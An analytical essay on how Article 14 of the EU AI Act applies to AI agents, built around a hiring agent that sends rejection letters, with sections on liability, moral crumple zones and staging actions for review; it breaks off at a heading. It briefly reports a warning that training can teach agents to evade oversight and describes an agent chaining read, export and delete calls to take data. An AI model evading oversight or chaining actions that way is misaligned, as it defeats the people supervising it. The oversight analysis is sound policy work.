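Final approval can meet some of Article 14's requirements and, for certain agents, most of them. A manager who can reject a shortlist before anyone acts on it has the override power that the article requires. But overseers must also be able to monitor a high-risk system and stop it, and a person who sees the work only once it is finished can do neither while the agent is running. No authority or court has had to decide how these requirements apply to agents, because the duties only take effect in December 2027.

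### The case for final approval

Article 14 requires that overseers have certain abilities but, except for remote biometric identification, does not say when they must use them. Nannini and colleagues conclude that Article 14 does not always require a person to step in before a decision. Whether someone must approve an action, watch it happen or review it later depends on the risk that remains after the provider's other safeguards.

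A company that relies on final approval can also appeal to proportionality, because overseers need each ability only "as appropriate and proportionate". If the hiring agent has scored 400 applications and nobody has acted on the scores, it has done little harm. The company can argue that a careful check at this point is proportionate and that supervising more than 1,100 tool calls would not be.

The manager can then reject, edit or ignore the shortlist. In the ordinary sense of the words, she can "disregard, override or reverse the output", as Article 14(4)(d) requires.

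One objection is that oversight must be possible while the system is in use, and the agent has stopped working by the time the manager reads the list. Baum and colleagues offer a possible answer by dividing an agent's runtime into specification (when a person sets the task and its limits), action, and inspection. On this view, the agent is still in use while she inspects its work. They consider rules set in advance, together with later inspection, "arguably in line with Article 14", but they do not defend inspection alone.

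Some accounts of oversight require less attention to individual cases than final approval does. The legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, describes a form in which people check only a system's overall results. In its example, AI decides on pay rises, and the overseer makes sure the results stay within a set level of parity without analysing individual rises. If Article 14 allowed this, a manager who examined every shortlist would be doing more than necessary.

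In its non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, says a human must be present "at some point in the process", but that human intervention in every decision cycle is often impossible or undesirable.

### The case against

Article 14 requires effective oversight for as long as a system is in use, and the hiring agent is in use from the moment it opens the first application. The European Commission's non-binding summary of the article refers to oversight "during their operation". People cannot oversee the agent for most of the time it is in use if they can't see or influence it until it has finished.

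The list of abilities supports this reading. Points (c) and (d) concern the system's output, while points (a) and (e) require that people be able to monitor and interrupt its operation. If the power to reject the output were always enough, the requirements about operation would be unnecessary. A provider could reply that proportionality lets it leave out an ability that would serve no purpose. That argument might work for a program that sorts files in a closed folder, but it is much less convincing for an agent that searches the web and writes to candidates.

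Article 14 also requires stronger oversight for more autonomous systems, which counts against relying on a single approval at the end. AESIA similarly advises that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the other checks and governance must be. A company that gives its agent longer tasks and has staff review the work only at the end therefore needs additional safeguards.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on Futurium, a discussion platform hosted by the European Commission, takes a stricter position. It argues that every consequential action needs its own recorded decision to permit it, refuse it or send it to a person. Its example is an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each call can look harmless, but together they can amount to stealing the data and removing the original.

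The post goes beyond the text of the Act. Article 14 does not mention individual actions, and it places the design duty on providers, not on deployers as the post says. The post also points readers to an open-source tool for recording such decisions. Still, its example shows a real weakness of final approval, because a person who receives only a tidy report would not see the sequence of calls.

In the comments, neither Remy Wehrung nor Henri Sirkkavaara, who defended the post, wanted a person to approve every action. Wehrung objected that regulators do not supervise banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes, and asked why the agent had received all three permissions. Sirkkavaara replied that banks score every transaction automatically and pass a small fraction to staff.

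Such scoring could accompany final approval and cover the part of the run that the approver does not see. It would not be enough by itself, because Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons". Someone has to receive the alerts and be able to act on them.

### The hiring agent in three versions

In each version, the agent scores 400 applications, writes 380 rejections and gives the manager a shortlist of 20. With *held letters*, the agent sends nothing to candidates until she approves, and she can open all 400 files. With *sent letters*, the agent sends each rejection as soon as a score falls below the cut-off, and she approves the 20 names afterwards. With *ten-minute approval*, the software is the same as with held letters, but she approves after ten minutes and opens none of the 380 rejected files.

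The table shows how far each version supplies the abilities in Article 14(4).

| Ability | Held letters | Sent letters | Ten-minute approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Mostly, if she can see a log of the run | Too late to protect the 380 | Available but largely unused |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Depends on design and training | Depends on design and training | Possible on paper, doubtful in practice |
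| (c) Interpret the output | Yes, if the scores are explained | Yes, but too late for the 380 | Only in part, without the rejected files |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse | Yes | Yes for the 20, uncertain for the 380 | Available but unused for the 380 |
| (e) Intervene or stop | Uncertain without a separate stop control | Only with a separate stop control | Uncertain without a separate stop control |

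**Understanding and monitoring.** Whichever version the company uses, the manager can learn the agent's capabilities and limits from its instructions and training, but the versions differ in what she can achieve by monitoring. If the letters are held, she can review the record of the run before any candidate receives a decision. An authority might accept this as monitoring because she can still correct any errors she finds.

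A reviewer with access to all 400 files would still need a log of the web pages the agent opened to discover that it had confused two people with the same name.

If the agent had already sent the letters, the same log would help her correct the agent before the next vacancy, but she could only try to repair the decisions in those letters. In all three versions, someone also has to compare results across vacancies, because a reviewer who approves one shortlist at a time can miss a pattern of discrimination.

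To keep overseers aware of automation bias, AESIA recommends training and a "forced error" mode, which tests whether users notice deliberate mistakes. For example, a hiring product could put a clearly unqualified person on a practice shortlist.

Any of the three versions could include awareness of automation bias, but awareness does not guarantee careful review. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. A manager who spends ten minutes on 20 names has 30 seconds for each, and she may accept the agent's ranking even if she knows about automation bias.

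For point (c), on interpretation, AESIA recommends explanations that move from general to specific, use language suited to the reader and include counterfactuals. A counterfactual states what would have changed the result, for example that a candidate would have made the shortlist with two more years of experience. If the letters are held, such explanations for all 400 candidates would let the manager question the ranking before the letters go out.

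In a ten-minute approval, she sees only the top of the ranking. If the candidate in 20th place scored 82 and the one in 21st place scored 81, the cut-off may separate two equally suitable people, but she cannot know this without looking below it. If she reviews the ranking after the letters have been sent, she can look below the cut-off, but the candidate in 21st place has already been rejected.

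**Overriding the output.** Held letters clearly supply the ability in point (d), since all 400 outcomes are still open when the manager reviews them.

Sent letters are a harder case because the article also mentions reversing an output, which is possible only once the output exists. The company could argue that the manager can reverse a rejection by writing to the candidate and reopening the application. Whether this is enough depends partly on what counts as the output, since she can change a score in the company's database but cannot unsend a letter. The candidate may also have accepted another job in the meantime.

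Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks, so a power to reverse rejections probably counts only if someone can use it while it still helps the candidate. A company has an arguable case if it reviews all rejections the same afternoon and keeps the vacancy open, but a weak one if it reviews them only when someone complains.

The manager cannot use final approval to stop the agent, because she gives it after the run has ended. If the letters are held until she approves them, refusing keeps the rejections in the drafts folder, and the company might call this a "similar procedure" to a stop button. But refusing cannot halt a web search that went wrong an hour earlier, so a separate stop control would be safer both legally and practically.

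The stop button matters much more when the agent sends the letters itself. Suppose it works through the applications in two hours and sends its rejections at an even pace. If a recruiter notices a fault after 30 minutes and stops the agent at once, 95 of the 380 letters have gone out. If nobody is watching, all 380 go out. A provider could satisfy the wording of point (e) by building the button, since the article does not specify how often someone must be there to press it.

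If the letters are held until a person approves them, the system could satisfy Article 14, provided it also has a usable log, clear explanations and a way to stop the agent. If the agent sends the letters before approval, the system probably fails Article 14 for the rejections unless people monitor the run or can reverse mistakes quickly. If the reviewer spends only ten minutes on approval, the product may still comply, but the company's use of it is open to challenge.

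### Must she read all 400 files?

At three minutes a file, the manager would need 20 hours to read every application. That would remove much of the reason for using an agent, and Article 14 does not expressly require a person to repeat all of the system's work.

She could instead spend an hour reading the 20 shortlisted applications and two hours reading a random sample of 40 rejected ones. If the agent had wrongly rejected five strong candidates, the sample would have a 43 per cent chance of including at least one of them. She would therefore have a reasonable chance of finding evidence of a problem, but little chance of finding all five.

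It is unclear whether this is proportionate. The article gives no sample size or time limit, and a fault that shuts out a protected group calls for more checking than one that occasionally misjudges a hobby. But ten minutes spent only on those selected is hard to defend as a safeguard against wrongful rejection, because the manager examines none of the rejected cases.

### The provider's design and the deployer's conduct

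The provider starts from the same position under Article 14 with held letters and ten-minute approval, because both use the same software. The provider has built in a hold, an override and access to the files. The two cases differ in how the hiring company uses these features, which is mainly a matter for Article 26.

If the company gave the manager only ten minutes between meetings, it would struggle to show that she had the support Article 26 requires. If she had two free days and chose to spend ten minutes, the company could say it had assigned a competent person with enough authority. Its case would be weaker if it knew she always worked this way.

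The provider cannot treat the manager's behaviour as entirely the customer's problem, because Article 14 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse and specifically mentions over-reliance. A provider can easily foresee that a busy manager will approve a plausible list without reading it, especially if the screen shows 20 names next to an approval button and puts the rejected applications behind several menus. A product that displayed some rejected applications before enabling the button would be easier to defend.

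Responsibility for the sent letters depends on why the product didn't hold them. A provider that gives customers no way to hold letters may have failed to design for effective oversight. If the hold was on by default and the instructions told customers to keep it on, a company that switched it off departed from the instructions.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act requires too little of deployers. In their reading, providers must specify oversight measures, but deployers do not have to implement them. Deployers' general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms, and their duty to monitor requires only passive observation and suspending use when certain risks arise. Their only explicit oversight duty is to assign competent people. AESIA's guide, by contrast, states that the deployer must implement the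 provider's measures.

AESIA's reading fits the text better, at least where the instructions are specific, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which describe the measures. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their resources for carrying out the measures, which presupposes that they carry them out. If the instructions tell a recruiter to reread 40 rejected applications for every vacancy, a company that never does so would find it hard to claim that it complies.

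Gardhouse and colleagues' argument is stronger when the instructions are vague. A manual that only recommends "appropriate human review" gives an authority little to enforce against the deployer. Providers also have a commercial reason to keep such instructions light, because customers may prefer a product that requires less work.

### Irreversible actions

Nannini and colleagues consider review after the fact insufficient if an action is irreversible and this leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They count emails to third parties, financial transactions, changes to live databases and the release of code to live systems as irreversible. In such cases they would require a way to intervene in real time, such as a confirmation before high-impact actions, an undo function where feasible, or limits on automation that the deployer can adjust.

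This test is more useful than a general rule for or against final approval. If an agent emails a candidate the wrong interview room, the action is irreversible, but a second email will usually solve the problem. A discriminatory rejection affects a fundamental right, and a later apology may not restore the opportunity. Rejection letters that have already been sent would therefore probably fail the test unless the company could reopen applications reliably and soon enough.

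The difficulty is deciding which risks are acceptable. The provider judges this first, and it has an interest in finding them acceptable. It might reason that each rejected applicant loses only a chance at one job. An authority might add up the harm from the same fault across all the provider's customers and disagree.

Nannini and colleagues suggest that the software pause only steps that depend on the pending decision, so the hiring agent could keep scoring and drafting while its letters were held. They also want closer oversight when a credit score falls near the decision threshold. In hiring, the manager would look more closely at candidates just below the cut-off, where a small error changes the result.

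They also warn that training can teach agents to evade oversight, even when their instructions forbid it. That is another reason for the software itself to block the letters until the manager signs.

### How much control do agents allow?

Gardhouse and colleagues make the more basic criticism that Article 14(4) presupposes control that is difficult to establish over agents. People must be able to understand the system's behaviour in real time, and it must be technically feasible to stop the system or reverse its actions. Agents may work too fast and in groups too large for people to follow, using reasoning that people only partly understand.

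They doubt that familiar safety tools will solve this. A kill switch triggered by particular events works only if someone has anticipated those events. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, but there may be no such state once an agent has taken an irreversible action.

The criticism is strongest if the hiring agent sends letters before the manager reviews them. If it holds them for her approval, she does not need to keep up with the agent, because its most important effects happen only after she has reviewed the work. Providers could design agents for many high-risk tasks, such as assessing loans or ranking applicants, to wait in the same way. An agent that manages part of an electricity grid could not wait for someone to review its work, so final approval would be of little use there.

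Delaying an agent's effects until a manager approves them does not ensure that the manager understands the agent. A firm that builds a hiring agent on another company's language model may not know enough about the model to explain its limitations. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model developers are not required to disclose enough detail to support close oversight. The manager might then have plenty of time and full authority but a poor explanation of when the agent tends to fail.

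### Approving every action

Anthropic opposes rules that require people to approve every action an agent takes. In its February 2026 study, as quoted on the third-party site jc-aiwiki, the company argues that such requirements "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would rather ask whether people are in a position to oversee the agent effectively.

Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but its experiment with permission prompts supports part of the argument, because the testers approved most of the dangerous commands. The argument is also largely compatible with Article 14, which does not require a person to approve each action for hiring or credit. It is an objection to a stricter rule that lawmakers might adopt, or to a strict reading of the current one.

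Approval at the end does not necessarily satisfy Article 14. The manager who receives her shortlist after the agent has sent 380 letters cannot protect the candidates who received them, so sent letters do badly under Anthropic's own criterion. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic acknowledges that agents have more room to misread what users want when people oversee them less.

### What kind of check can people do well?

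Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden, wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a 2026 commentary on the Act. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises her analysis, in which she organises the article's requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment.

These criteria distinguish problems that the hiring manager's signature hides. If the letters are held until she approves them, she has authority over all 400 outcomes, but she may lack comprehension if the scores come without explanations. If she approves them in ten minutes, she may have both authority and comprehension, but her working environment leaves her no time to use them. Fink writes that the system sets officials up for failure when they are formally responsible for a decision but lack the understanding or time to influence it.

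Final approval usually involves double-checking whether an algorithm's output is accurate. Fink also argues that people are not very good at this, but that they can listen to those affected and give them the procedural safeguards they are entitled to. Oversight works best if an organisation defines its purpose in advance and gives people tasks they can perform well.

Under this approach, the hiring manager might talk to candidates whose careers do not fit the agent's categories, or hear from those who think it misread their application, instead of scanning 20 scores for errors. She could learn things that are not in the file or the log. But if she hears only from people who object after a rejection, she will miss those who don't object, so these conversations would complement a check before release but could not replace it.

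*Better together*, a legal article on fairness and the AI Act, gives three reasons for human oversight: people may reduce bias and error, they can be held accountable when an AI system cannot, and they can bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. The article finds that the Act only partly implements these aims. Final approval is an example, because a signature identifies an accountable person even if she did not consider anyone's circumstances.

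Fink also warns against using a human overseer as an excuse to weaken other safeguards. This warning matters because a company might otherwise use the proportionality argument to claim that it needs less testing when a manager signs off at the end.

### Who could settle the question?

The provider will usually be the first to decide whether final approval satisfies Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act does not require a regulator to approve AI systems before sale and requires an outside assessment only in limited circumstances. A firm that sells a hiring agent will therefore normally make this decision itself, and may have to defend it later.

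Standards bodies could narrow providers' choices. If the European standard on human oversight eventually specifies when retrospective review is acceptable, providers that follow it will have a presumption of conformity. Providers may still comply in another way. If standardisation fails, the European Commission can issue binding "common specifications".

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the standards on accuracy provide measures and methods but no threshold at which a system is accurate enough. A standard on oversight could similarly describe several forms of review without settling which agents may rely on which form. Industry representatives also make up much of the committee that drafts the standards.

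International guidance may not help much with agents. Nannini and colleagues observe that the draft ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight of AI, assumes a clearly bounded system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer. That assumption fits a system that produces a finished shortlist well enough, but not a group of agents that pass work to one another and act along the way.

Once the duties apply, national market surveillance authorities can examine individual cases, and the Commission's AI Office can do so for some agents built on their developer's own model. According to Nannini and colleagues, the authorities can access documentation and source code. They could use these to check whether the software holds letters, records web searches and lets a person override a score.

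It would be harder to establish whether the oversight is effective. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present. He argues that an authority can observe procedures, such as how staff are assigned and trained, but cannot directly observe this ability. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, another Futurium post, suggests more revealing questions. Months after a clinician overrode an AI recommendation, could the hospital show what the clinician saw, which version of the model produced the recommendation and how confident that version was?

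*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. The choice of test could decide a case. Ten-minute approval might pass a checklist, because the company has a trained manager, an approval step and a working reject button. An experiment with known errors among the rejected candidates would show that the manager misses them, because she never opens those candidates' files.

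Courts will ultimately decide what "effectively overseen" means. A company that contests a penalty could raise the question in a national court, which could refer it to the CJEU. A ruling may take years. The CJEU gave its SCHUFA judgment more than five and a half years after Article 22 of the GDPR began to apply, and a similar interval would put its first ruling on Article 14 in the middle of 2033.

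## Who answers for the harm when a reviewer could not have caught the error?

The AI Act allows fines against providers and deployers but gives injured people no right to compensation. In *AI Liability in Europe*, Botero Arcila (2023) asks who should pay if an AI tool discriminates against someone while a human-resources professional supervises it: the developer, the company that bought the tool, or the professional. EU product-liability law will soon make it easier to claim against the developer for some kinds of harm, even if a reviewer approved the faulty output. This change does not cover discrimination alone, so a rejected job applicant will have to rely on other laws.

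Whether it is fair to blame the reviewer depends on whether she could have found the error. Courts have fined lawyers for signing filings that cited invented cases, but those lawyers could have caught the error by looking the cases up. If the hiring agent marks a candidate down because of a web page about someone else with the same name and keeps no record of the page, the manager could read the whole application without discovering the mistake.

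### How blame reaches the reviewer

If the candidate complains, the company needs only minutes to name the manager who approved the shortlist. It takes much longer to find out who decided not to log web pages, who designed the manager's screen and who gave her an hour for the review. Some of those people work for the provider.

Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when the whole system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen even if no one intends it.

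One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. Early headlines blamed human error, and one news report mentioned the control room's poor design only at the end.

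Melanie Fink, the Leiden law professor, has a similar concern about Article 14. According to Nannini and colleagues, she warns that an overseer may become a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs responsibility for failures they could not realistically have prevented. Elish also uses the term, which predates Fink's analysis. Fink connects it to her warning about weakened safeguards. That warning would apply if a hiring company stopped testing for confused identities because a manager signs every shortlist.

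Sterz and colleagues consider causal power, epistemic access and self-control together sufficient for moral responsibility. The manager could have rejected the shortlist, but she had no access to the fact that mattered, so her signature alone does not make her responsible for the mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about someone who reviews 300 of an agent's proposals in an eight-hour day, or one every 96 seconds. The book treats that person's approvals as evidence that the oversight design failed. It also notes that accountability under the GDPR stays with the controller, and that no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an agent acts for and the person who reviews its work.

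Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. She expects those perceptions to influence official reports and to discourage people who believe they were at fault from using their legal rights.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the software. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault after months of inquiries. Errors by AI agents doing office work may also take a long time to emerge, which gives investigators time to look beyond the reviewer. But the AI Act generally requires companies to keep logs for a minimum of only six months, so the company may have deleted the evidence that would clear the reviewer.

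### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Safety driver Rafaela Vasquez's job was to monitor the car's systems and take over in an emergency.

Whenever Uber's system was driving the modified Volvo, it switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. Uber had also prevented its software from braking hard in an emergency, to avoid erratic driving. The software sounded an alert only about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for the driver to react. If the software failed to recognise a pedestrian in time, the only remaining safeguard was for the driver to notice and brake.

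The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, published its final report in November 2019. It gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. The NTSB also found that Uber had assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its drivers ineffectively and done too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a system that usually works. Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars the autumn before the crash, and its managers rarely checked the recordings of drivers' behaviour.

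In March 2019, a county prosecutor concluded that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Vasquez was the only person charged, initially with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls her a liability sponge and attributes her distraction to the way attention declines during passive monitoring. That decline was foreseeable, so there is good reason to hold the company responsible too. But based on the NTSB's findings, she could have caught the error.

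Vasquez had seconds to react, and the car kept moving if she did nothing. A manager who gives final approval can leave the shortlist until the next day if the hiring agent holds its letters, so she has less excuse for not looking. But Vasquez could see the road for herself, whereas the manager may know only what the agent shows her, in which case paying closer attention would not reveal the namesake.

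The legal consequences also differ. Police investigate a death in the street, but they probably won't investigate a wrongful rejection, and many rejected candidates never learn that anything went wrong. An office reviewer is therefore more likely to be disciplined than prosecuted.

### Green's case against oversight mandates

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies and found two problems. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool with known faults on the grounds that an official will correct them, then blame the official if they go uncorrected. Green would therefore expect an oversight requirement to do harm even if every agency followed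 it, because agencies might otherwise have fixed or rejected the flawed tools.

Others have criticised the AI Act on similar grounds. Verfassungsblog (2025) objects that Article 14 assumes overseers have almost superhuman abilities to monitor, interpret and intervene. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the Act relies on oversight without evidence that it works. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) is more cautious. It cites Green's concern about an illusion of control as a risk that arises when organisations fail to deal with the practical difficulties.

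The experiments described earlier support Green's first point for some tasks. Professional testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and reviewers of finished code missed more than half of the silent defects. But catch rates varied greatly with the task and the reviewer's skill, so these results do not show that people can never oversee an agent effectively.

Green would place the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use the algorithm. Before adopting it, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it proposes. The agency could proceed only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved this justification.

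If a regulator imposed the same burden on the hiring company, the company would need evidence that managers with this screen and this amount of time find wrongful rejections. A promise that a manager would approve every shortlist would not be enough. Green's proposal concerns governments, though, and a private company has no equivalent of democratic approval. A strict burden of proof could also block an imperfect system that makes fairer decisions than the people it would replace, unless the regulator compared the two.

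### What a named reviewer can still do

One reply to Green is that a reviewer who often misses errors may still be useful when someone contests a decision. If the rejected candidate learns why she scored badly, she can point out that the web page is about someone else. The manager could not have discovered this from the file, but can confirm it in a few minutes and reopen the application. She mainly needs someone who will read her objection and has the authority to act on it, even if that person often misses errors when reviewing the original shortlist.

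This fits Fink's view that people are better at listening to the people affected than at double-checking outputs. According to Leiden University, she distinguishes between oversight roles that focus on a system's output, on its process and on accountability.

Naming a reviewer also creates a duty to look. If a manager must sign the decision and explain it to a candidate who asks, she has a reason to open the file first. If nobody has that duty, even an obvious mistake may go unnoticed.

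This reply works only if the reviewer has real power and the candidate knows enough to object. It also doesn't support the claim that the manager catches errors before the letters go out. A company could justify her role to Green's satisfaction by showing that she handles complaints well and can reverse decisions, but it would still need another safeguard against the errors.

### What the Product Liability Directive changes

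The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault, and expressly covers software, including AI systems. Member States must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of non-professional data. Discrimination and purely financial loss are not enough by themselves. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a client who loses money because a financial agent relied on stale data. The directive would probably not cover that loss because it is purely financial.

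Suppose a hospital's medical agent reads a patient's weight of 154 pounds as 154 kilograms and calculates a dose 2.2 times too high. A pharmacist who never meets the patient sees the drug, the dose and a green tick, but not the weight, and approves the order. The patient is seriously ill for weeks.

The directive first helps her get evidence. Once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs and test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

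She must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But the court must **presume a defect** in any of these cases:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- she shows that the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered
- she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use

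If the patient establishes the defect and her injury is typical of it, the court must also presume causation. A further presumption of defect, causation or both applies if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. Htin describes this presumption as if the difficulty were enough. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

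A breach of the AI Act could help her. Nannini and colleagues regard failure to meet the Act's accuracy requirements as strong evidence of a defect. A claimant might argue that a breach of Article 14 is also strong evidence if the screen hid information the pharmacist needed. For AI in medical devices, however, these requirements apply only from August 2028.

The directive also covers cases where a third party contributed to the harm. Suppose the damage is €200,000 and a court considers the hospital and its pharmacist 30 per cent responsible. If the product was defective, the patient can still claim the full €200,000 from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover €60,000 from the hospital under national law. The court can reduce the patient's compensation if she was at fault herself, but not because someone else approved the order.

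The manufacturer could still argue that a product designed for professional review is not defective merely because it sometimes needs correcting. That argument would be plausible if the screen showed the weight beside the dose, but weak if the pharmacist had no way to see the error.

### What remains to national law

The directive does not generally cover claims against the organisation that used the product. The patient would usually have to claim against the hospital or the pharmacist under national negligence law or, for the hospital, possibly under a contract. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier to prove, but Bauer notes that the Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025 and has planned no replacement.

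Negligence rules differ between countries, but a claimant generally has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. A pharmacist who could not have seen the wrong weight was not careless to miss it. The patient would do better to question the hospital's decision to give the pharmacist that screen. Employers are also generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so the hospital would usually pay even if the pharmacist had been careless.

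Htin analyses these questions with the Learned Hand formula, which American courts often use. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose this type of error injures one patient every four years at a cost of €400,000, so P × L is €100,000 a year. If showing the weight beside each dose costs €10,000 a year and prevents nearly all these injuries, the hospital is negligent under the formula if it doesn't show it. Having a second pharmacist spend six minutes recalculating each of 20,000 orders a year would take 2,000 hours and, at €60 an hour, cost €120,000, so the hospital would not be negligent under the formula for omitting that check.

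The formula works less well when nobody can check the output. Htin's example is a tool that detects tumours from patterns no doctor can see. The burden of verifying its results approaches infinity, so a court might find that nobody was negligent, or might infer carelessness from the bad outcome. He proposes treating a deployer as negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the task around human abilities. He would also presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless it followed a recognised standard. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also argues that the law should distinguish between oversight arrangements, because many failures are outside the human's control.

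The rejected candidate has options besides a negligence claim. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination. The GDPR gives her a right to compensation if unlawful processing of her data caused her damage. In *juris* (2024), the CJEU ruled that a controller cannot escape this liability merely by blaming a person acting under its authority, so the hiring company could not avoid it just by blaming the manager who signed.

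## How can an organisation arrange human review and test that it works?

The hospital in the dosing example could have prevented the overdose by showing the pharmacist the patient's weight. Much of what a reviewer can catch depends on choices like this, which an organisation makes before its agent starts work.

Two public guides give practical advice. Singapore's IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework for agentic AI on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. Spain's supervisor, AESIA, revised its guide to Article 14 on 10 December 2025. AESIA planned to update the guide after the omnibus, but the omnibus left Article 14 unchanged, so the advice on meeting that article is still usable.

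### Sort the agent's actions

An organisation first needs a list of what the agent can do outside its own workspace. Nannini and colleagues say the provider's foundational compliance task is to inventory the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For each action, the organisation can then ask how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo the action. IMDA notes that an action may be hard to reverse because of what it triggers, such as a contract or a sale.

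Dayos, a business-automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, also asked whether a person could realistically review each step. It sorted its internal IT requests into three tiers. An AI agent handles about 60 per cent, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a selection. For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it before it runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

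Dayos puts access requests in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. However, withdrawing access does not always undo its effects. If the agent gives the wrong person access to the payroll folder, that person may read the files before an engineer withdraws the access.

The hiring company might sort its agent's actions like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Arrangement |
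|---|---|---|
| Read an application | Nothing to undo | Allow and log |
| Change a candidate's score | Yes, if the system keeps the old score | Allow, log and check samples |
| Search the web for a candidate | No, the search engine has received the name | Decide when approving the plan |
| Write a rejection letter | Yes, until it goes out | Hold as a draft |
| Send a rejection letter | Only in part | Require approval first |
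| Delete an application | Not if it is the only copy | Block |

The main difficulty is keeping the list current, because every new tool adds actions. Sorting also fails if it relies on a command's name and ignores what the command does. Tencent's CodeBuddy, for example, lets developers permanently allow a command that fetches documentation, but it can require fresh approval if a later command begins the same way and also writes an unexpected file.

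### Hold outside effects until someone approves them

With a drafts folder or other staging area, as for the held letters, the agent can finish most of its work without affecting anyone.

For high-risk uses, AESIA advises that a person usually needs to validate each action before it takes effect, even when there are many. It does not particularly recommend automatic action with later review, because the harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse.

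In AESIA's example of a system that proposes public aid, an official can examine families' applications one by one and sets the final amounts. The equivalent in hiring would be for a person to decide on each of the 400 candidates, which is much more work than checking a sample of the rejections. The guide also accepts that people often cannot intervene in every decision cycle, so it does not settle how much sampling is acceptable. A company that samples should at least record why it considers its sample sufficient.

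Holding work for review causes delay. If the agent finishes on Friday evening and the manager returns on Monday, candidates wait over the weekend. That matters little in hiring, but a customer with an urgent problem may not be able to wait for someone to approve a reply.

The hold fails if the agent can send letters another way, such as through a second email tool that nobody restricted. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work. The hiring company could tell its agent to send an unapproved letter to a test address. The software should also lock each letter once the manager approves it, so that the agent can't change the text before sending it.

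### Approve the plan where the method matters

Plan approval is worth a person's time when there are several reasonable ways to do a task and the choice between them affects people, such as whether the hiring agent may look candidates up online. IMDA suggests that reviewers may do better to edit a plan than just accept or reject it. If the company always wants the same procedure, IMDA considers it more reliable to build the steps into the software than to instruct the agent to follow them. Nobody then needs to approve a plan each time.

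Someone who knows the work has to be available at the start to approve the agent's plan, and the approval is of little use if the plan is vague or the agent departs from it. A check partway through can help. At Bank of Singapore, part of the banking group OCBC, agents draft memos on where a client's wealth comes from. Staff review the work after the agents have assessed the client's financial documents, and then approve the final memo. Without the earlier check, a wrong income figure could carry through the whole analysis.

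### Require permission for the few irreversible actions

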